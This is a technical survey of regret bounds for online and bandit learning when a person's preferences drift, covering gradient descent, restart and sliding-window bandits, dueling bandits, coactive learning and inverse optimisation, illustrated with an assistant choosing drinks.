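Counting segments works poorly for choices on a continuous scale. If someone's preferred strength of tea changes by 0.001 every morning, each morning counts as a new segment, although yesterday's choice is still nearly right.

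Online gradient descent handles this case. The learner chooses a point $x_t$ from a convex set whose points are at most $D$ apart, then incurs a convex loss $f_t(x_t)$. It takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the loss, to $x_t - \eta \nabla f_t(x_t)$, and moves to the nearest point in the set if the step lands outside it. Let $G$ be the largest possible length of the gradient $\nabla f_t$. If the assistant chooses a tea strength between 0 and 1 and the loss is the distance from the preferred strength, then $D = G = 1$, and the gradient depends only on whether the tea was too strong or too weak.

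For any comparator point $u_t$, one step satisfies

$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t) \le \frac{\lVert x_t - u_t\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t+1} - u_t\rVert^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

If the learner does much worse than the comparator, the step must bring it closer to $u_t$. When the comparator stays still, the squared distances cancel from one round to the next and leave at most $D^2/(2\eta)$. When the comparator moves a distance $d$, the squared distance to it grows by at most $2Dd$. Adding up all the rounds gives

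$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(u_t) \le \frac{D^2 + 2D P_T}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta T G^2}{2},$$

where $P_T$ is the comparator's path length. Setting $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ yields $G\sqrt{T}(D + P_T)$. Zinkevich proved a bound of this order, $\sqrt{T}(1 + P_T)$, in 2003.

The bound holds for every comparator sequence at once. A constant comparator has $P_T = 0$ and gives external regret, while a slowly moving one can follow real drift without following daily noise. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, prefer this kind of bound to one that compares the learner only with the best point of each round, which they consider too pessimistic when losses are random draws from a fixed distribution.

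A learner that knew $P_T$ could take larger steps when there was more drift. Choosing $\eta$ to minimise the bound gives a regret of at most $G\sqrt{T(D^2 + 2DP_T)}$, which is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order. They divide the $T$ rounds into about $P_T/D$ equal blocks and let the comparator jump to a new point at the start of each. Within a block of length $n$, an opponent who picks the losses can force a regret of $(GD/2)\sqrt{n}$ against the best fixed point. The total regret over all blocks is then at least $(G/2)\sqrt{TDP_T}$.

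The algorithm Ader achieves the optimal order of regret without knowing $P_T$. It runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and averages their choices using exponential weights. For 10,000 rounds it needs eight copies. One copy's step size is always within a factor of two of the best step size, and finding that copy adds little regret.

With $D = G = 1$, losses between 0 and 1, and $T = 10{,}000$, the guarantees with their constants are:

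| Path length $P_T$ | Fixed step | Step tuned to $P_T$ | Ader | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 365 | 50 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 436 | 809 | 150 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,418 | 2,273 | 500 |

Ader has the worst guarantee when there is no drift. With a path length of 100, however, the fixed-step guarantee exceeds 10,000, the most anyone could lose, so it is uninformative.

Zhang and colleagues also extend Ader to drift that the learner can partly predict. If a person likes strong tea on weekdays and weak tea at weekends, the ordinary path length grows by up to 2 every week. An assistant given this pattern can instead use a path length that counts only departures from it. A later paper, *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020), gives an algorithm that limits dynamic regret over every stretch of rounds as well as over the whole game.

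### Restarts and sliding windows

An assistant with bandit feedback learns only the reward of the drink it chose. Exp3 estimates the rewards of all actions by dividing the reward it received by the probability of choosing that action, and counting every other action's reward as 0. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy for rarely chosen actions, so Exp3 sometimes picks an action uniformly at random.

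Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, adapt Exp3 to drifting rewards by restarting it every $w$ rounds, which discards everything it has learned. Their analysis splits dynamic regret into a part due to learning and a part due to rewards changing between restarts.

The regret from learning is measured against the best single action in each block. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Exp3's regret is $\sqrt{Kw}$ per block, so the total over $T/w$ blocks is $T\sqrt{K/w}$.

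Staleness is the expected reward lost by playing a block's best single action instead of the best action in each round. If expected rewards change by a total of $V_j$ during block $j$, then in any round the block's best action is at most $2V_j$ worse than that round's best action. If the gap were larger, that round's best action would be better throughout the block, because neither action's expected reward can change by more than $V_j$. Staleness is therefore at most $2wV_j$ in the block, and at most on the order of $wV_T$ overall.

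Short blocks waste time on relearning and long ones rely on old information. The two costs are equal when

$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{w}} = wV_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = K^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3},$$

and each cost is then $V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For $T = 10{,}000$, $K = 4$ and $V_T = 9$, the best block length is about 170 mornings and the rate is about 1,530.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor in $K$. Besbes and colleagues prove this by choosing one action at random in each block and making it slightly better than the rest. The advantage is too small for a learner to identify the action reliably before the block ends, and what it learned in earlier blocks doesn't help.

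The theorem as stated has a constant of about 11.9, which raises the guarantee for the four drinks to about 20,300, twice the largest possible regret. With $V_T$ fixed at 9, the stated guarantee drops below $T$ only after about 83,000 mornings, or 228 years. Choosing the block length with the constants included lowers the guarantee at 10,000 mornings to about 7,800. In simulations with two actions and a fixed variation budget of 3, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. The fit was looser when the budget grew as $\sqrt{T}$, which allows more drift, with an estimated exponent of 0.92 rather than the predicted 0.83.

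A sliding window drops old observations gradually instead of all at once. The version in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) estimates each action's reward from recent rounds only, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest total. Choosing the window length involves the same trade-off as choosing the block length.

### Abrupt changes

If the preference changes abruptly $S$ times and stays constant in between, a learner could do better by restarting at each change. It would lose about $\sqrt{Kn}$ on a segment of length $n$. The total over the $S+1$ segments is largest when they are equally long, at about $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$, usually written $\sqrt{SKT}$. For $T = 10{,}000$, $K = 4$ and $S = 9$, $\sqrt{SKT}$ is 600.

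Nine complete reversals, such as from tea to coffee and back, also give $V_T = 9$, so both rates apply to the same person. Restarting on a fixed schedule gives 1,530, because each reversal can spoil most of a block, while restarting at the reversals gives 600. With $V_T = 9$, the switching rate is lower up to about 58 switches. If the rewards drift a little every morning, a learner that restarted at every change would never learn anything, so the variation rate is the useful one.

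Under both rates, regret per round vanishes only if drift becomes rarer as the game goes on. If a person's preference reverses once a year forever, $S$ and $V_T$ grow in proportion to $T$, and the rates stay at about 0.10 and 0.22 per morning, however many years the assistant serves them. The learner then lacks the no-regret property, although it may still be useful.

### When the amount of drift is unknown

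To choose a block length, the assistant needs to know $V_T$, which nobody knows in advance. When the learner has full information, Ader solves the corresponding problem by running copies with different settings. This works less well with bandit feedback, because only the copy that chooses the drink gets direct feedback on its choice. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, report that an approach of this kind for a related bandit problem adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to the regret bound, or 1,000 at $T = 10{,}000$. The approach may still help in practice. In a simulation in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), such an algorithm had much lower regret than a sliding window when the variation budget grew as $T^{1/3}$.

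The alternative is to detect changes and restart learning. The assistant can detect that the person likes its usual drink less, because the rewards for serving it fall. But those rewards stay the same when a drink it stopped serving becomes the favorite, so the assistant has to keep trying rejected drinks. It must do this rarely enough that the trials don't lose more reward than the drift does.

Wei and Luo credit Auer, Gajane and Ortner, along with a separate group, with the first near-optimal bandit algorithms that don't need to know the amount of drift, both from 2019. Their own method, MASTER, extends this to other kinds of learning problem. It takes an ordinary algorithm designed for a stable environment and runs it as follows:

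1. It works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, with one copy of the algorithm assigned to the whole block.
2. It schedules shorter copies at random times within the block. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, there are 16 slots for copies of length 64, and it fills each with a probability of about 1/4.
3. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round makes the choice and learns from the reward, while the others pause.
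4. It restarts from blocks of length 1 if a copy earns clearly more than the earlier optimistic estimates allowed, which suggests that some action has improved. It also restarts if rewards are clearly lower than those estimates promised.

A new short copy has no record of past failures, so it tries every drink again. Combined with a standard bandit algorithm, MASTER has regret of order $\sqrt{LKT}$ or $(K\Delta)^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{KT}$, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The term $\Delta$ measures the same thing as $V_T$, and $L$ is the number of segments on which all expected rewards stay constant. This number can be much larger than $S + 1$.

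These rates are optimal, but the theorem guarantees little at realistic horizons. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examine the margins that the two restart tests use. With $T = 10{,}000$, rewards would have to exceed the optimistic estimates by at least 71 to trigger the first test, or fall short of them by about 24 to trigger the second. Neither can happen, since rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the full detection scheme can't work until $T$ reaches about 1.24 billion, so at shorter horizons MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. They also prove that the regret bound exceeds $T$ for horizons up to $4 \times 10^{14}$. In their simulations with abrupt changes, methods that restart using standard statistical tests for change consistently outperformed MASTER.

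More recently, Crippa and colleagues applied these guarantees to several players learning at once, each with low regret against comparators that can switch a limited number of times. If the game changes rarely enough and the comparators can switch at least as often as the game does, then under mild conditions the players' joint behaviour follows the game's coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by changing to a single fixed action. When the game never changes, the stronger guarantee does not narrow the set of possible long-run outcomes, so it can't by itself rule out poor coordination. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' 2026 algorithms require the assistant to have low tracking regret.

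### Where the rewards come from

All of these algorithms need numerical feedback after every round. Multiplicative weights and Fixed Share need the reward of every action, gradient descent needs the gradient, and the bandit algorithms need the reward of the action taken. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assume that the assistant sees its reward.

A real assistant often gets no numerical reward. A person who is served coffee when they wanted tea may drink it without comment. If the assistant counts silence as a reward of 1, it will learn that coffee was right. If it skips the silent rounds, it learns only from the rounds when the person reacted, which may not be typical.

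When people do give ratings, their use of the scale may drift independently of their preferences. Someone who rates every drink 0.5 in the first year and 0.9 in the second adds 0.4 to $V_T$, although their ranking of the drinks has not changed. A method that detects changes in reward may then restart and discard information that was still correct.

Trying out drinks also means that the person sometimes gets a worse one. With the settings that Besbes and colleagues recommend, an assistant facing four drinks and $V_T = 9$ picks a drink completely at random on about 13% of mornings, for as long as it runs. The regret bound accounts for the worse drinks, but the person may also lose patience with the assistant or change what they ask for, which the model leaves out.

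Choices are often easier to observe than rewards. If an assistant offers a person two drinks and they take one, it learns which drink they preferred, but not by how much or whether they wanted either.

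## Proofs for a learner that sees only choices

A person can reveal a preference without giving a reward, by choosing between two options the assistant offers, replacing its suggestion with something better, or acting for themselves while it watches. Researchers have proved regret bounds for each kind of feedback. When the preference is fixed, many of these bounds grow as slowly as those for a learner that sees rewards. When the preference drifts, the bounds depend much more on how the person makes choices.

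### Comparisons between two options

In a dueling bandit problem, the assistant offers two of $K$ options and sees only the person's choice, which depends on a preference matrix. Its entry $q_t(a,b)$ is the probability that they take $a$ when the choice is between $a$ and $b$ in round $t$, so $q_t(a,b) + q_t(b,a) = 1$. For example, these might be one person's probabilities of taking the drink in the row over the drink in the column:

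| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Coffee | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Tea is the Condorcet winner, meaning the person takes it more than half the time against each of the other drinks. Some matrices have no Condorcet winner, for example when someone usually takes tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea.

If the assistant offers $a_t$ and $b_t$, its regret in that round against a comparator $c_t$ is

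$$\frac{q_t(c_t, a_t) + q_t(c_t, b_t) - 1}{2}.$$

With tea as the comparator, offering coffee and water has a regret of 0.3. Offering tea and coffee has a regret of 0.1, even though the person can take the tea. The regret is zero only if the assistant offers tea twice, but then the person has no choice to make and the assistant learns nothing. To notice drift, the assistant therefore has to keep offering real choices and accept some regret.

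Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two copies of Exp3 that compete with each other. Each copy picks one of the two drinks and receives a reward of 1 if the person takes its drink and 0 otherwise. The choice has become a reward, so the analysis of Exp3 applies. For a fixed comparator $c$, the average of the two copies' regrets is

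$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T \big[q_t(c,b_t) - q_t(a_t,b_t)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T \big[q_t(c,a_t) - q_t(b_t,a_t)\big].$$

Because $q_t(a_t,b_t) + q_t(b_t,a_t) = 1$, this equals the assistant's regret. Each copy faces an opponent that adapts to it, but a slightly modified Exp3 still has low external regret against such an opponent. The assistant's regret against the best fixed option is therefore of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, whether or not a Condorcet winner exists.

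Saha and Gupta handle drift by adding a redistribution step like the one in Fixed Share. If the comparator has $S$ segments and the assistant is given $S$, its dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, again up to logarithmic factors. If it isn't given $S$, the bound rises to $S\sqrt{KT}$. For four drinks, 10,000 mornings and ten segments, these rates are about 630 and 2,000.

A second bound, of order $V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, uses the variation budget $V_T$, which here is the sum of the largest changes in any entry of the matrix from one round to the next. The assistant has to know $V_T$ to achieve this bound. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on either dynamic rate by more than logarithmic factors. The same rates are the best possible for a learner that sees the reward of its own action, so seeing only choices doesn't worsen the rate when the amount of drift is known.

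The logarithms matter at realistic horizons, however. Regret in this problem can't exceed 1/2 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 mornings. The theorem multiplies $\sqrt{SKT}$ by $\ln(KT/\delta)$, where $\delta$ controls the probability that the bound fails. For a bound that holds with 90% probability, the logarithmic factor is about 13.6, which raises the bound from 630 to about 8,600. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the bound wouldn't fall below the maximum possible regret until about 35,000 mornings. The corresponding figure for a fixed comparator is about 880 at 10,000 mornings, well below the maximum of 5,000.

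In Saha and Gupta's simulations, regret grew at about the predicted rates. An older algorithm, REX3, which has no guarantee for dynamic regret, performed nearly as well.

### When the number of changes is unknown

ANACONDA, the algorithm of Kleine Buening and Saha, doesn't need to know how much the preference drifts. Its regret bound depends only on how often the Condorcet winner changes. It works as follows:

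1. It keeps a set of good options, which at first contains all of them, and offers random pairs from this set.
2. It removes an option once another has beaten it by a clear margin over some stretch of rounds.
3. At random times, it runs a trial of random length in which all the options return, including those it has removed.
4. When the good set is empty, it concludes that the winner has changed, and starts again with every option.

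The trials serve the same purpose as the short copies in MASTER.

Kleine Buening and Saha describe Saha and Gupta's bound as depending on every change in the preference matrix. As stated, though, that bound holds for any comparator with $S$ segments, including one that always plays the Condorcet winner. ANACONDA's main advance is therefore that the assistant no longer has to know the number of changes, though it adds the assumption that every round has a Condorcet winner.

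With $S$ changes of winner, ANACONDA's regret is of order $K\sqrt{(S+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The abstract omits the factor $K$, which matters little for four drinks but a lot for 20. With 20 drinks and nine changes over 10,000 mornings, the rate is about 6,300, compared with 1,400 for an assistant that knows the number of changes and uses Saha and Gupta's algorithm.

The full bound also contains a factor of $\log^3 T$, which is about 780 at 10,000 rounds. With four drinks, nine changes and a constant of 1, the bound would become informative only after about $2 \times 10^{11}$ rounds. The rule for removing options would also be slow with a constant of 1, typically taking about 5,400 of the 10,000 mornings to remove a drink that lost every comparison with some other drink.

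If there is no Condorcet winner, the assistant can use Borda scores. An option's Borda score is its average probability of being chosen over another option picked at random. In the matrix above, tea has a score of 0.8. Some option always has the highest score, but estimating the scores requires offering options alongside poor alternatives. Saha and Gupta prove a weaker dynamic bound for this case, which grows as $T^{5/6}$, up to logarithms, when the numbers of options and segments are fixed.

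### Which changes have to cost regret

Kleine Buening and Saha's stricter count includes only significant shifts. A significant shift occurs once every option has, at some point since the last one, fallen clearly behind the best option. Suk and Kpotufe (2022) showed that regret can depend on the number of significant shifts alone when the learner sees rewards. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proves that such a guarantee is not generally possible when the learner sees only comparisons, even if every round has a Condorcet winner.

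Their counterexample has three options, which could be coffee with a biscuit, plain coffee, and tea. A fair coin decides each morning whether the person is hungry. If they are hungry, they always choose coffee with a biscuit over plain coffee, and otherwise they always choose plain coffee over coffee with a biscuit. Tea loses to the coffee option they prefer that morning with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, and beats the other coffee option with the same probability.

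An assistant that always serves tea has a regret of only $\varepsilon$ per morning. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$, tea never falls clearly behind, so there are no significant shifts. But an assistant can't discover that tea is the safe choice, because every comparison, including the one between the two coffees, comes out 50–50 when averaged over the coin flips.

For a second person, tea and plain coffee swap roles, so plain coffee is the safe option. This person's choices look exactly the same to the assistant as the first person's. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, offering plain coffee to the first person has an average regret of 1/4, and so does offering tea to the second. If a fraction $x$ of the assistant's offers are tea and the rest are plain coffee, its regret per morning is $(1-x)/4$ with the first person and $x/4$ with the second. These add up to 1/4, so one of them must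 be at least 1/8. Offering coffee with a biscuit doesn't help, because it has a regret of 1/4 with both people. The worst-case regret is therefore at least $T/8$, or 1,250 over 10,000 mornings.

This doesn't contradict the bounds based on all changes of winner. The winner changes on about half of all mornings, so those bounds grow in proportion to $T$ here.

Suk and Agarwal show that significant shifts are enough if the matrix satisfies two conditions in every round. The person must have an overall ranking of the options, and if they rank $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then:

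- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** the preference for $a$ over $c$ is at least as strong as the preference for $a$ over $b$ and the preference for $b$ over $c$.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** the preference for $a$ over $c$ is no stronger than the other two preferences added together.

The strength of a preference is its probability minus 1/2. The biscuit example satisfies the first condition but not the second. On a hungry morning, the preference for the biscuit over plain coffee has strength 1/2, but the strengths of the two preferences that involve tea add up to only $2\varepsilon$. Suk and Agarwal also construct an example that satisfies only the second condition, and the same impossibility result holds there.

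Both conditions hold if each option has a utility and the probability of choosing one over another is a logistic function of the difference in utility. An assistant can then compare two options through a third. With $\tilde S$ significant shifts, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm has a regret of order $\sqrt{K(\tilde S+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors that include $\log^3 T$, and doesn't need to know $\tilde S$. Because the algorithm doesn't have to estimate every pairwise preference accurately, its bound grows with $\sqrt K$, whereas ANACONDA's grows with $K$.

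However, the logistic model oversimplifies how people choose. A person can easily have a strong preference between two versions of the same drink but be nearly indifferent between either version and a different drink, and the model can't represent this pattern.

### Corrections to the assistant's suggestion

In coactive learning, the assistant makes one suggestion and the person replies with something they like better. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced this model for cases such as when a film service recommends one film and the customer rents another. The reply only has to be better than the suggestion, because the customer may never have come across the best film in the catalogue.

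A list of features describes each option. In round $t$, let $\phi_t(y)$ be the feature vector of option $y$, and let the person's utility be $\theta \cdot \phi_t(y)$, where $\theta$ is the hidden preference. The assistant keeps an estimate $w_t$, which starts at zero. In each round:

1. It suggests the option $y_t$ with the highest score $w_t \cdot \phi_t(y)$.
2. The person replies with $\bar y_t$.
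3. It updates its estimate to $w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi_t(\bar y_t) - \phi_t(y_t)$.

Suppose the features are "hot" and "sweet", and $\theta = (0.8, 0.3)$. Cocoa, with features $(1,1)$, is worth 1.1 to the person. Tea, with features $(1,0)$, is worth 0.8, and water is worth 0. The assistant first suggests water and the person asks for tea, so the estimate becomes $(1,0)$. Tea and cocoa now have the same score. If the assistant suggests tea and the person asks for cocoa, the estimate becomes $(1,1)$, and the assistant suggests cocoa from then on.

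A guarantee requires some minimum quality of correction. Let $y_t^*$ be the best option and $U_t$ the person's utility. Feedback is $\alpha$-informative, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, if

$$U_t(\bar y_t) - U_t(y_t) \ge \alpha \big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big) - \xi_t.$$

When $\xi_t = 0$, this means the correction gains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible improvement. Asking for tea after an offer of water gains 0.8 of a possible 1.1, or about 73%. The slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ allows for corrections that gain less than that fraction. The assistant doesn't need to know $\alpha$.

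The proof has three steps. Let $d_t = \phi_t(\bar y_t) - \phi_t(y_t)$ be the change in the estimate, and suppose every feature vector has length at most $R$. Then $d_t$ has length at most $2R$.

First, the estimate can't grow quickly. The assistant suggested the option with the highest score, so $w_t \cdot d_t \le 0$, and

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 2 w_t\cdot d_t + \lVert d_t\rVert^2 \le \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 4R^2.$$

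After $T$ rounds the estimate has a length of at most $2R\sqrt T$.

Second, $\theta \cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_t \theta\cdot d_t$, which is the total utility the person gained through corrections. This can't exceed the product of the lengths of $\theta$ and $w_{T+1}$, which is at most $2R\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt T$.

Third, the total loss is at most $1/\alpha$ times the sum of these gains and the slack. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret:

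$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big) \le \frac{2R\lVert\theta\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^T \xi_t.$$

With $R = \lVert\theta\rVert = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no slack, the total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 400. If the assistant updates only once every $k$ rounds, the first term of the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$, or about 2.6 for weekly updates. The bound also holds in expectation if corrections are $\alpha$-informative only on average.

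Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt T$ rate in general. In their construction, each round involves a new feature, so past corrections give no information about the current choice. The average regret is then $2/\sqrt T$, which equals the upper bound for $\alpha = 1$. People's tastes usually carry over from one situation to the next, so an assistant can often do better.

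The theorem doesn't limit losses that the person never corrects. When the person accepts a bad suggestion without correcting it, the gain is zero, so the slack has to be $\alpha$ times the loss. Dividing by $\alpha$ then puts the whole loss back into the bound.

### Corrections under drift

Shivaswamy and Joachims assume a fixed $\theta$, but their argument extends to a preference $\theta_t$ that drifts. The first step doesn't involve the preference at all, so it still holds. In the second step, rearranging the sum of gains gives

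$$\sum_{t=1}^T \theta_t\cdot d_t = \theta_T\cdot w_{T+1} - \sum_{t=2}^T(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})\cdot w_t \le 2R\sqrt T\,\big(\lVert\theta_T\rVert + P_T\big),$$

where $P_T$ is the path length of the preference. If corrections are $\alpha$-informative for the person's current preference and there is no slack, the total regret is at most $2R\sqrt T(\lVert\theta_T\rVert + P_T)/\alpha$. This has the same form as Zinkevich's bound for gradient descent with a fixed step.

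In the example above with $R = \lVert\theta\rVert = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, four complete reversals of the preference give $P_T = 8$ and raise the bound from 400 to 3,600. Restarting the assistant every 1,250 rounds reduces the bound to about 2,260. In general, if the preference's length never exceeds 1, restarting every $T/P_T$ rounds gives a bound of $4R\sqrt{TP_T}/\alpha$. Choosing this schedule requires knowing the path length $P_T$.

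Recovery can be much faster than these bounds guarantee. If the person in the cocoa example gives up sugar and $\theta$ becomes $(0.8, -0.3)$, they ask for tea when the assistant suggests cocoa. The estimate goes back to $(1,0)$, and at most one more correction makes tea the clear choice. Recovery is this fast even after 5,000 mornings of cocoa, because the estimate changes only when the person corrects the assistant. Multiplicative weights, by contrast, can take thousands of mornings to recover.

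### Watching a person act

When the assistant only observes a person's choices, it can use inverse optimisation to look for a preference that would explain them, assuming that the person chooses the best action available. It needs to know the person's constraints and the general form of the objective they are minimising.

Suppose a person can afford ten drinks a week and would ideally have 8 coffees and 6 teas. Their loss is half the squared distance from this ideal, so they buy 6 coffees and 4 teas. The purchase shows that they want two more coffees than teas, but not how many drinks they want in total, because an ideal of 7 coffees and 5 teas would have led to the same purchase.

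Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, measures how badly a candidate preference $\theta$ explains an observed action $x_t$ by

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \big\lVert \Pi_t \nabla_x c_t(x_t;\theta)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $c_t$ is the person's cost, and $\Pi_t$ keeps only changes that leave resource use unchanged. In the example, these are swaps of coffee for tea. If the person would gain from a swap under $\theta$, $\theta$ doesn't explain what they did. The ideals $(8,6)$ and $(7,5)$ both have a loss of 0, while $(7,7)$ has a loss of 2.

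After each observation, the algorithm adjusts its estimate to reduce this loss, using gradient descent or its generalisation, mirror descent. A single action determines the loss of every candidate preference, so the assistant has full information and doesn't need to experiment. If the losses are convex and their gradients are bounded, regret is of order $\sqrt T$ against the best fixed preference and $\sqrt T(1+P_T)$ against a changing one. Cha writes $V_T$ for the amount of drift, but defines it as the path length. Ader should improve the second rate to $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, since it works under similar conditions.

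These bounds concern how well the assistant explains the person's actions, which can differ greatly from how well it serves them. An estimate of $(7,5)$ explains the ten-drink purchase perfectly. But if the person can later afford 14 drinks and wants all 14, an assistant that relies on this estimate buys only 12.

Cha proves that, when the gradient is linear in the preference, an estimate that explains the observed actions well is also accurate if those actions are sufficiently sensitive to every part of the preference. The drinks example fails this condition. In one of Cha's simulated allocation problems with noiseless observations, the estimation error was about $10^{-15}$ when the condition held and averaged 2.37 when it failed. In another simulation with gradual drift, regret for explaining the actions was 1.09, while regret for the resulting decisions was about 626.

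### A claim of a faster rate

Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, estimate an investor's aversion to risk from their portfolios. They claim a regret bound of order $\sqrt T + P_T$ when this aversion drifts (they write $D$ for the limit on the path length). This is lower than the general lower bound of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. If $P_T$ grows as $\sqrt T$, the claimed rate is $\sqrt T$ and the general lower bound is $T^{3/4}$, so changing the constants cannot reconcile the two bounds.

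The general lower bound lets an opponent choose the losses, and it applies to a learner that has to act before it sees later rounds. In the portfolio problem, the losses come from a specific model, and the estimator uses all $T$ portfolios at once. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the claimed bound also isn't a guarantee for an assistant that has to act each day.

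The proof doesn't establish the claim even for this estimator. It takes the $\sqrt T$ bound against a fixed comparator and adds an amount proportional to each change in the preference. But a change can cause losses in every later round until the estimate catches up. If someone's preferred tea strength jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through 10,000 mornings, the path length is 1, so the proof adds only a constant. Yet any fixed strength is wrong by a total of 5,000 over those mornings.

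The claim would hold if each choice revealed the current preference exactly. An assistant could then serve today the strength the person preferred yesterday. If its loss were the distance from the preferred strength, its total loss after the first round would be at most $P_T$, with no need for the $\sqrt T$ term. But the portfolio theorem doesn't assume that choices are this revealing. Cha and colleagues treat the observed portfolios as only approximately optimal, and their proof that the preferences can be recovered relies on comparing several portfolios.

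With noisy choices, the claimed rate is too low even in a simple version of the problem. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the preferred strength, and each observation equals that strength plus random noise. Every $n$ rounds, the preference is drawn afresh from two values about $1/\sqrt n$ apart. The learner can't reliably distinguish these values from $n$ observations, so the average loss is of order $1/n$ per round, and the total is of order $T/n$. Later rounds don't help, because each draw is independent. With $n = T^{1/3}$, the path length $P_T$ is of order $\sqrt T$ and regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, which exceeds any constant multiple of $\sqrt T + P_T$ when $T$ is large.

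Cha and colleagues found in simulations that regret divided by $\sqrt T$ levelled off, and they take this as support for their theorem. But the levelling off doesn't distinguish their rate from the slower ones, because $\sqrt T + P_T$, $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ and $\sqrt T(1+P_T)$ all grow as $\sqrt T$ when the amount of drift, $P_T$, is fixed.

### Demonstrations after a mistake

Exact choices can be very informative even if the person gives them only occasionally. Amin, Jiang and Singh introduced repeated inverse reinforcement learning in 2017 to study an assistant that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person demonstrates what they would have done whenever the assistant does badly enough to surprise them.

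A one-dimensional example shows why a fixed preference leads to few surprises. Suppose a person values a coffee at an unknown amount $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the price changes daily. The assistant keeps an interval of possible values for $\theta$ and buys a coffee if the price is below the interval's midpoint. The person objects only if the decision leaves them worse off by more than 0.01, and then shows whether they would have bought the coffee.

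An objection means that the price lies between the midpoint and the true value, so the demonstration rules out at least the half of the interval on the other side of the midpoint. After seven objections the interval is shorter than 0.01, and no further mistake can be large enough to surprise the person. The number of surprises therefore doesn't grow with $T$, although smaller mistakes can still add up to $0.01T$.

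This argument fails when preferences drift, because the true value may move outside the interval. Someone who used to value a coffee at 0.3 and now values it at 0.8 will object whenever the assistant refuses to buy one at a price well inside that range. An assistant that never widens the interval again will keep making the same mistake.

But exact demonstrations also make the drift easy to detect. If a demonstration contradicts the interval, or if the person objects when the interval is already shorter than 0.01, the preference must have changed. An assistant that restarts each time this happens faces at most $8S+7$ surprises for $S$ changes, or 79 for nine changes. It doesn't need to experiment, because the person speaks up whenever a mistake is large. The result depends on people being attentive and consistent, since a single careless demonstration could rule out the true value or trigger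 an unnecessary restart.

### Feedback, assumptions and rates

The rates below are for total regret and omit constants and logarithms, except in the last row, which gives the number of surprises. $S$ is the number of changes in the best option or, in the last row, in the preference. $\tilde S$ is the number of significant shifts.

| Feedback | Assumption about the person | Fixed preference | Drifting preference |
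|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options (Saha and Gupta) | Chooses at random according to a preference matrix; the assistant knows $S$ or $V_T$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$ or $V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Choice between two options (Kleine Buening and Saha) | Has a Condorcet winner in every round | $K\sqrt T$ | $K\sqrt{(S+1)T}$ |
| Choice between two options (Suk and Agarwal) | Satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{K(\tilde S+1)T}$ |
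| Improved answer (Shivaswamy and Joachims) | Has a linear utility and gives $\alpha$-informative corrections | $\sqrt T/\alpha$ | $\sqrt T(1+P_T)/\alpha$, by the extension above |
| Observed action (Cha) | Acts optimally, or nearly so, under a cost function whose form the assistant knows | $\sqrt T$, for explaining actions | $\sqrt T(1+P_T)$, for explaining actions |
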